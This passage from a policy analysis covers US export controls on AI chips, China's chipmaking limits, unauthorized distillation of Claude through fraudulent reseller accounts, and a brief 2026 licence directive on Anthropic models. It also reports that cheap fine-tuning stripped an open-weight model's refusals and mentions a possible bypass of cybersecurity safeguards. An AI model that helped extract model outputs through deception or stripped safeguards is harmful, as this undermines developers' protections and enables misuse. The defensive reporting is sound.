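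Splitting a large rental between neighbouring buildings does not avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data between them as a unified whole. The rule also covers later changes of use, so if a Norwegian data centre buys chips for European customers and afterwards rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, it needs a licence at that point. BIS will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the administration could still approve large rentals, for instance as part of a deal with Beijing.

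Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus threatening to cut off future chips, which would seriously hurt an operator planning to expand. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals significant but contestable.

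Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one. Both would need a separate licence to rent ByteDance more than the permitted amount of computing power.

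The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have chips made abroad through a subsidiary. Advanced chips are presumed to be restricted AI chips unless the foundry can show otherwise, and the rule leaves the foundry fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country to which such chips can be exported only with a licence.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that by early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business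 delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return if BIS grants licences.

### What the rule cannot reach

Export controls do not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. The controls also have no effect on chips already smuggled into China, though the people who sent them may be punished.

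Rentals below the limit remain unrestricted. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could use 757 H100s at each of four unconnected sites. That wouldn't help much with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites would make them count as one site. Inference is easier to divide, since each user's request can go to a different site. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models overseas.

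BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show someone, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for both. To enforce the exemption, BIS would have to know which kind of system the chips in a particular building were running.

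The licence requirement for data centres also depends on what the exporter knows. BIS expects exporters, data centres and foundries to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. An honest investigation can still miss a well-disguised front company, and sellers have little commercial reason to investigate thoroughly. BIS has therefore threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

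### Staff and location checks

The new rule makes BIS, which had already lost at least 30% of its export-control staff, responsible for overseeing large data centres worldwide. Officials have to review the licence applications, read the reports on American-owned sites and send people to inspect suspicious ones. They took more than two years after opening the case on Megaspeed, a single company in a cooperative country, to restrict its purchases.

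*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip controls depend on being able to check where chips are and who uses them after the sale, but provide no way to do so. A location check would provide part of what is missing. A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip, the chip answers using a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away.

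If the server were in Singapore, a chip in Johor, just across the strait, could respond almost at once. A chip moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Network congestion could also delay a response, and a smuggler could disconnect the chip. But BIS would then know which of many thousands of chips had stopped responding, and could send its few inspectors to check on those first.

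A location check would not detect remote access, because a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. To detect remote access, BIS would need information about customers and workloads. Cloud companies already record much of this for billing, including chip-hours and power use. Ansari reports that software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to hide their activity. Meters built into the chip could count its calculations directly, but by one estimate they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

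## China's effort to make its own AI chips

Chinese developers can buy domestic AI chips without obtaining a US licence, smuggling hardware or using a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. If China could make enough good AI chips, US controls on selling and renting them would lose most of their force. As of late 2026, it cannot, because its factories lack both the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn enough of their processors into finished AI chips and the machines to make better processors. The ones they can make are several years behind Nvidia's.

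### Printing fine patterns with older machines

The wavelength of its light limits how closely a lithography machine can draw lines on a silicon disc, or wafer. In a single exposure, the smallest possible half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is:

half-pitch = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. These "immersion" machines therefore have a resolution limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with an NA of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres.

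The "seven" in a seven-nanometre process doesn't correspond to any measurement on the chip. The closest wires are about 40 nanometres apart (a half-pitch of 20), which is too fine for one DUV exposure. But a factory can print every second wire, then shift the pattern by 40 nanometres and print the wires in between. Finer patterns take more passes.

This method, multipatterning, takes up machine time and ruins some chips. If the second pattern lands a few nanometres off, wires touch or break. Each pass also adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and if 99% of chips survive each extra step, only about 82% survive 20 of them.

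SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its chips on machines from ASML. According to American Affairs, Huawei's most advanced designs require SMIC to push these machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields (the share of chips that work). SMIC's newest process, N+3, produces the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's phones. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown found denser circuits than before but much lower energy efficiency than foreign rivals. Epoch AI puts the density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a five-nanometre process this decade.

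### The controls on chipmaking machines

The US rule of October 2022 covered chipmaking tools as well as AI chips. American companies needed a licence to equip a Chinese factory that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a licence to work for such a factory or service its machines, so US toolmakers withdrew their engineers. Triolo objects in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that nobody in the industry still considered 16 or 14 nanometres advanced.

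China could still buy chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington reached an understanding with both governments in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands followed in September with a licence requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

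Huawei provided the first public test of these measures in August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a seven-nanometre processor from SMIC, during a visit to China by the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The phone showed that the controls had not stopped SMIC from making advanced chips, but it was little evidence about the Dutch and Japanese measures, which were only just taking effect. SMIC already owned the DUV machines it needed, and had made a small seven-nanometre chip for mining Bitcoin before the October 2022 rule. Three years after the phone's release, SMIC's best process is still in the seven-nanometre class, while TSMC has advanced two generations. The controls seem to have slowed SMIC's progress without removing its existing capabilities.

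The export controls also had large gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that toolmakers could sell advanced DUV machines anywhere in China except to certain named companies. Unlisted companies bought equipment that the listed ones could not. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which leads China's work on HBM and could still buy American tools in September 2025. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). In December 2024, BIS added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, restricted more types of tools and extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad.

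Servicing remains an important gap in the export controls because lithography machines need constant maintenance. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies, and servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. Since ASML's machines print every advanced chip China makes, the servicing ban could do more damage than another ban on sales. Chinese factories are already preparing for it by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

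### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has absorbed engineers from a start-up linked to Huawei and from the state lithography company SMEE. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 a year.

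The Chinese lithography machine can reportedly make seven-nanometre chips through multipatterning. SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong are due to receive the first units for testing rather than production. Nobody has published figures for the machine's speed or for its alignment accuracy, on which multipatterning depends. Many of its parts come from Japan, and a future export control could cut off the supply. Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries of parts have limited production of the machine this year.

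Forecasts for these DUV machines differ widely. The bank UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points to the mid-2030s, based on ASML's history. That forecast predates the July news, but a handful of test machines doesn't refute it. SMEE announced a similar machine in 2023 that no factory put into use.

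A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a chip. Huawei coordinates the project, which involves more than 3,000 researchers. Beijing wants chips from the machine by 2028, though Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic.

The main difficulty is making the light bright enough, because a dim source takes too long to expose each wafer. ASML's sources deliver around 600 watts, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source made almost entirely from Chinese parts. Even that source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and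 stages.

UBS thinks China is unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade, and the experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) agree. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results.

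### Yield

AI chips suffer more from manufacturing defects than phone chips because they are larger. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these work, the same defect rate gives a yield of only 12% for an AI processor of 800 square millimetres.

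Huawei has responded by making its processors smaller. Its best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%. But the 950 has less processing power than the 910C, and about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

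TSMC made many of the pieces for Huawei's 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. China can therefore manufacture less by itself than Huawei's earlier sales suggest.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights doubts that N+3 is suitable for large AI chips, because of its low yields. Epoch AI nevertheless believes Huawei uses N+3 for the 950. SMIC can partly make up for low yields by producing more wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be more than enough for Huawei's AI chips.

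A rough calculation supports this. A wafer has room for about 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres. If only 10% worked, 20,000 wafers a month would still yield enough pieces for 140,000 chips, at two pieces per chip. That is slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Making chips this way would be expensive, and Huawei's phones and other Chinese chip designers compete for the same capacity. But the calculation suggests that the number of processors SMIC can print does not currently limit production.

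### Memory

The tightest limit on China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out during 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the smaller XMC.

Huawei has designed its products around the shortage of HBM. The Ascend 950PR uses slower memory, probably from CXMT, which can make it in large quantities. Huawei intends this chip for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed. Huawei puts the HBM in the 950DT, which is meant for generating the answer and has memory two and a half times as fast.

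*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without disclosing who made it. The lack of volume production casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese suppliers would provide enough HBM for about 240,000 chips in 2026. However, production should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

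### Packaging and software

China is better placed in packaging. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, and most of the tools for the newest technique, hybrid bonding, are not under export controls. Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon face to face through tiny copper pads. Huawei wants to use it to stack one layer of circuits on another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. It calls this method LogicFolding.

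Huawei has started stacking circuits in phone chips, where it reports a 54% increase in density, and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Yield is again the problem, because both layers have to work. At Epoch AI's example rates, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre AI processors would. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

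In the meantime, Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips. The next version is meant to link 8,192. At that size, distant chips share congested connections, so the system's speed depends heavily on how well the software assigns related work to nearby chips.

CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running trained models on Ascends is easier. Tao (2026) notes in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Party-run Global Times, that an open-source project now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. Epoch AI thinks CANN could catch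 up if Chinese developers use it more and report problems, much as American laboratories have helped Nvidia.

### How many AI chips China makes

The best-known estimate of how Huawei's chip output compares with Nvidia's comes from Chris McGuire, who helped write the 2022 controls and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. In December 2025 he multiplied the processing power of each company's chips by the number he expected it to produce. His widely quoted figures, which have Huawei producing 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, are his high case. They assume Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle case assumes half as many chips and gives less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

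Epoch AI later worked from the memory supply, asking how many chips each source of memory would allow Huawei to finish in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Its processing power equals that of about 880,000 H100s, which is 3.8% of Nvidia's output, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6%. The smuggling figure is very uncertain because it comes from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, but removing it would hardly change the result.

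Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so all Chinese designers together would produce roughly 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Cambricon, the most prominent of the other designers, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. To make them, it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's manufacturing capacity and for HBM.

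These comparisons measure arithmetic speed, so they understate Huawei's performance at inference, which also depends on memory speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic speed per dollar, but both companies offer the same memory speed per dollar.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Even if China expanded HBM production 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Better chips could come sooner than these projections assume, though that wouldn't increase the supply of HBM. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027.

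### State money and electricity

The Big Fund, China's state chip fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that the third round is now shifting towards lithography and chip-design software. In March 2026 several industry leaders, including a co-founder of SMIC, called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. The merger of engineering teams at Aishengna fits that request.

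Beijing also creates customers for these companies. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The rule guarantees sales even for inferior machines and gives toolmakers the factory experience they need to improve them.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. This is one of its clearest advantages because Huawei's large systems use a great deal of power, which IEEE ComSoc identifies as a weakness. But power is a fairly small part of the cost of computing. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run an H100 at 1.4 kilowatts for four years costs about $3,900, roughly a ninth of the chip's launch price. A Chinese chip that needed three times as much power for the same work would add about $8,000 to the electricity bill.

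China has enough electricity for that, and can supply new data centres without the long waits for grid connections that delay many American projects. For now it has few chips to power. Even if each chip drew 2 kilowatts, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need 3 gigawatts, less than 0.1% of China's generating capacity.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls have pushed China to build what it used to buy. Paul Triolo, a partner in a consultancy that advises companies on China, writes that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" Chinese alternatives while costing American toolmakers the revenue that pays for research. Chinese state media make a similar argument. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible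 whatever Washington does.

China's effort to make its own chips began before the US export controls of 2022. In 2014, when American companies could still sell China almost anything, the government set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Huawei released the first version of CANN, the software for programming its AI chips, in 2018. Beijing would have kept trying to replace foreign chips even without the 2022 controls.

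There is also good evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese products. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases by the country's factories rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, exceeding the government's target of 30%. The flash memory maker YMTC used to buy around half of its equipment from American companies, and it had little reason to risk switching to Chinese tools while it could still get equipment that worked. After Washington restricted the company in 2022, it began moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

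Chip buyers also turned to Huawei, which expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. These companies would mostly prefer Nvidia's chips. James (2026) writes in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that American sanctions have given SMIC a captive market for AI chips.

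Factors other than US export controls also contributed to the growth of China's chip industry. The AI boom raised demand for chips everywhere. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, which its chief executive attributed to new capacity and to high prices in a worldwide memory shortage (Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips and made factories buy Chinese tools. It might have done so without the controls, or it might have acted only because Washington had shown that it could cut off supplies. The effect of the controls can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what China would have done with the same ambitions but without the controls.

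Chinese suppliers have more than 40% of the domestic market for etching and deposition tools but only 18% for lithography, where foreign restrictions have been among the longest and strictest. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck. The difference in market share suggests that losing access to foreign tools doesn't automatically produce a domestic substitute. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because lithography is also the hardest technology to copy and Chinese factories can still import some DUV machines.

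The controls have probably increased China's incentive to make its own chips but reduced its ability to make them. McGuire emphasises the reduced ability, citing Huawei's low output as proof that the controls work, while Triolo emphasises the increased incentive, citing investment and the growth of Chinese toolmakers. The loss of foreign chips, memory and machines limits China's computing power immediately. Any gain from a stronger domestic tool industry will take longer, and for the most advanced chips it depends largely on lithography machines that few experts expect before the 2030s.

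## Controlling access to the models themselves

A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model can still use an American one over the internet, or train its own model on the American model's answers. Chip controls don't prevent either, so in 2025 and 2026 American companies and officials began to restrict who could use the best American models. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were publishing the weights of many of their models, and by late 2026 members of Congress were trying to limit American use of those models.

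### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and adjusts the weaker model's weights until it answers similarly. This costs far less than working out independently how to produce such answers. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

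The dispute is about distillation without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese laboratories get access anyway through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request usually seems harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It used internet addresses and other technical data to attribute the accounts to particular companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to individual researchers.

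DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished response. A worked solution teaches a model more than the answer alone. In other requests, Claude graded answers, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error.

Anthropic has published these counts, where an exchange is one request and its response:

| Company | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges with Claude |
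|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million |

The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of around 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds day and night. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and training on its replies.

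The US government made similar accusations on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names six Chinese companies and lists Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

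### How much distillation contributes

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned from them. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1% of the total that Anthropic disclosed in February, although its R1 model did more than any other to change American views of Chinese AI. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens if each response had 1,000. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training a large model, but it is a lot for post-training, in which developers teach skills such as coding and step-by-step reasoning. Distillation could therefore contribute a lot to those skills but very little to a model's other abilities.

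EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, takes the threat seriously but treats the counts as company allegations. It adds that test scores can't separate the effects of distillation from Chinese engineers' own progress.

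The advisory also conflicts with some models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch. The agencies more plausibly claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Fable 5 was open to the public for only about three weeks before Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so Moonshot probably added the data late in training.

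Anthropic uses distillation to defend the chip controls. It argues that the controls appear to have failed only because outsiders do not see how much Chinese progress comes from American models. It also argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. However, if distillation lets a laboratory with fewer chips stay close behind, chip controls alone give the United States a shorter lead. Anthropic accepts this and wants the government to act on both chips and distillation.

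Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation. He also questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

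### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic's own defences may provide better evidence. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes several of these methods. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning, and older models can't access the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also charges for some malicious requests without returning anything useful.

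If distillation is as important as the agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind once such defences have been in place for a while. By early December 2026 it was too soon to tell. Distillers may also have moved to other American companies, as Anthropic warned they would. According to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), Chinese laboratories can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, which is harder to prevent.

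The White House has addressed distillation in a memo, but Zhou found in mid-October that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it. Washington had also not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, though such a listing would not stop a company from using false accounts. David Sacks suggested that US companies' own defences made government action less urgent. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models.

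A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is meant to keep foreign developers from copying American models. Hansen (2026) supports both the bill and Entity List sanctions in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, arguing that the time gained would let American companies develop AI more safely. Distillation now mainly violates companies' terms of use, which American companies have little hope of enforcing in China.

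The effect of a law against distillation would depend on how lawmakers define the offence. Ding cites Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as arguing that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American AI. Universities and start-ups in the United States also train small models on the outputs of large ones. A ban on the technique would affect them more than a laboratory in Beijing, which is beyond the reach of American courts. Strict detection can also hurt them, because a researcher testing a model with thousands of similar prompts may look like a distiller. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but acknowledges that its defences may disrupt some legitimate users.

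A narrower law would target fraudulent accounts and the resellers that run them, without restricting the training method. That would fit the evidence better, because deception distinguishes the Chinese campaigns from ordinary research.

### Refusing to sell access

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to companies with majority owners there, wherever the companies operate. Like the US chip rules, the ban covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). The ban keeps out companies that identify themselves honestly, but Alibaba's alleged campaign, more than six months later, used false accounts.

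Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run the model without having trained it. In January 2025, the US government's AI diffusion rule therefore created the first export control on weights. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which would take 20,000 H100s about five months at 40% of their peak speed. The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone could already download them. The Trump administration never enforced the control and has since rescinded it.

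### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further than the diffusion rule. In a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it covered access to a model as well as the model itself.

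Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new regulation. Commerce normally sends such letters privately to warn an exporter about particular customers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that this one covered all foreigners worldwide.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. The government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit the model's use for cybersecurity tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. An official told NBC News that the administration had earlier asked the company to delay the release and that Anthropic had refused, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models*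 (2026). The official wanted the models restricted until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take several weeks.

The letter did not order Anthropic to switch the models off for Americans, but US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Fortune (2026) reports that the restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American bank with a licence to use Claude would probably have foreign staff too, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and kept older ones available.

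Commerce then allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The directive did little to help the US compete with China in particular. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies, and the letter applied equally to a Canadian hospital and DeepSeek. It may have interrupted the distillation of Fable 5 for 18 days. The directive matters mainly as a precedent because it showed that the US government can cut off access to an American model within hours, and that a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to cut off Americans as well.

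### Why China's laboratories publish their weights

Neither an American company nor the US government can take back a model once its weights are public. There is no account to close, and every copy works as well as the original. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how easily users can also remove a model's safeguards. Chinese developer Zhipu's newest open-weight model at first refused about 95% of harmful requests. Further training, which cost an estimated $4,400, reduced that to between 3% and 6%.

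Even when a large model's weights are published, most individuals can't afford to rent the hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 H200s. A company or a government can easily rent that much hardware.

Chinese developers have several reasons to give their models away. Foreign companies that would not send customer data to a server in China can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Users also supply the chips, which helps a developer that is short of them. A little-known developer can also win users and a reputation quickly.

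Beijing has encouraged the practice. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who wanted to combine cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for foreign users to leave. State investment funds and subsidised computing help the developers bear heavy losses in the meantime.

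It is less certain that Chinese laboratories will keep publishing their best models. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), argues that they were already moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. Moonshot then announced K3 as an open-weight model in July, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that it packed a year of unresolved policy debates "into a single news cycle". Zhipu's model followed by September. Some of China's strongest models still came with public weights in the summer of 2026, but the terms have become stricter. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

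### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they found that US companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good at the work.

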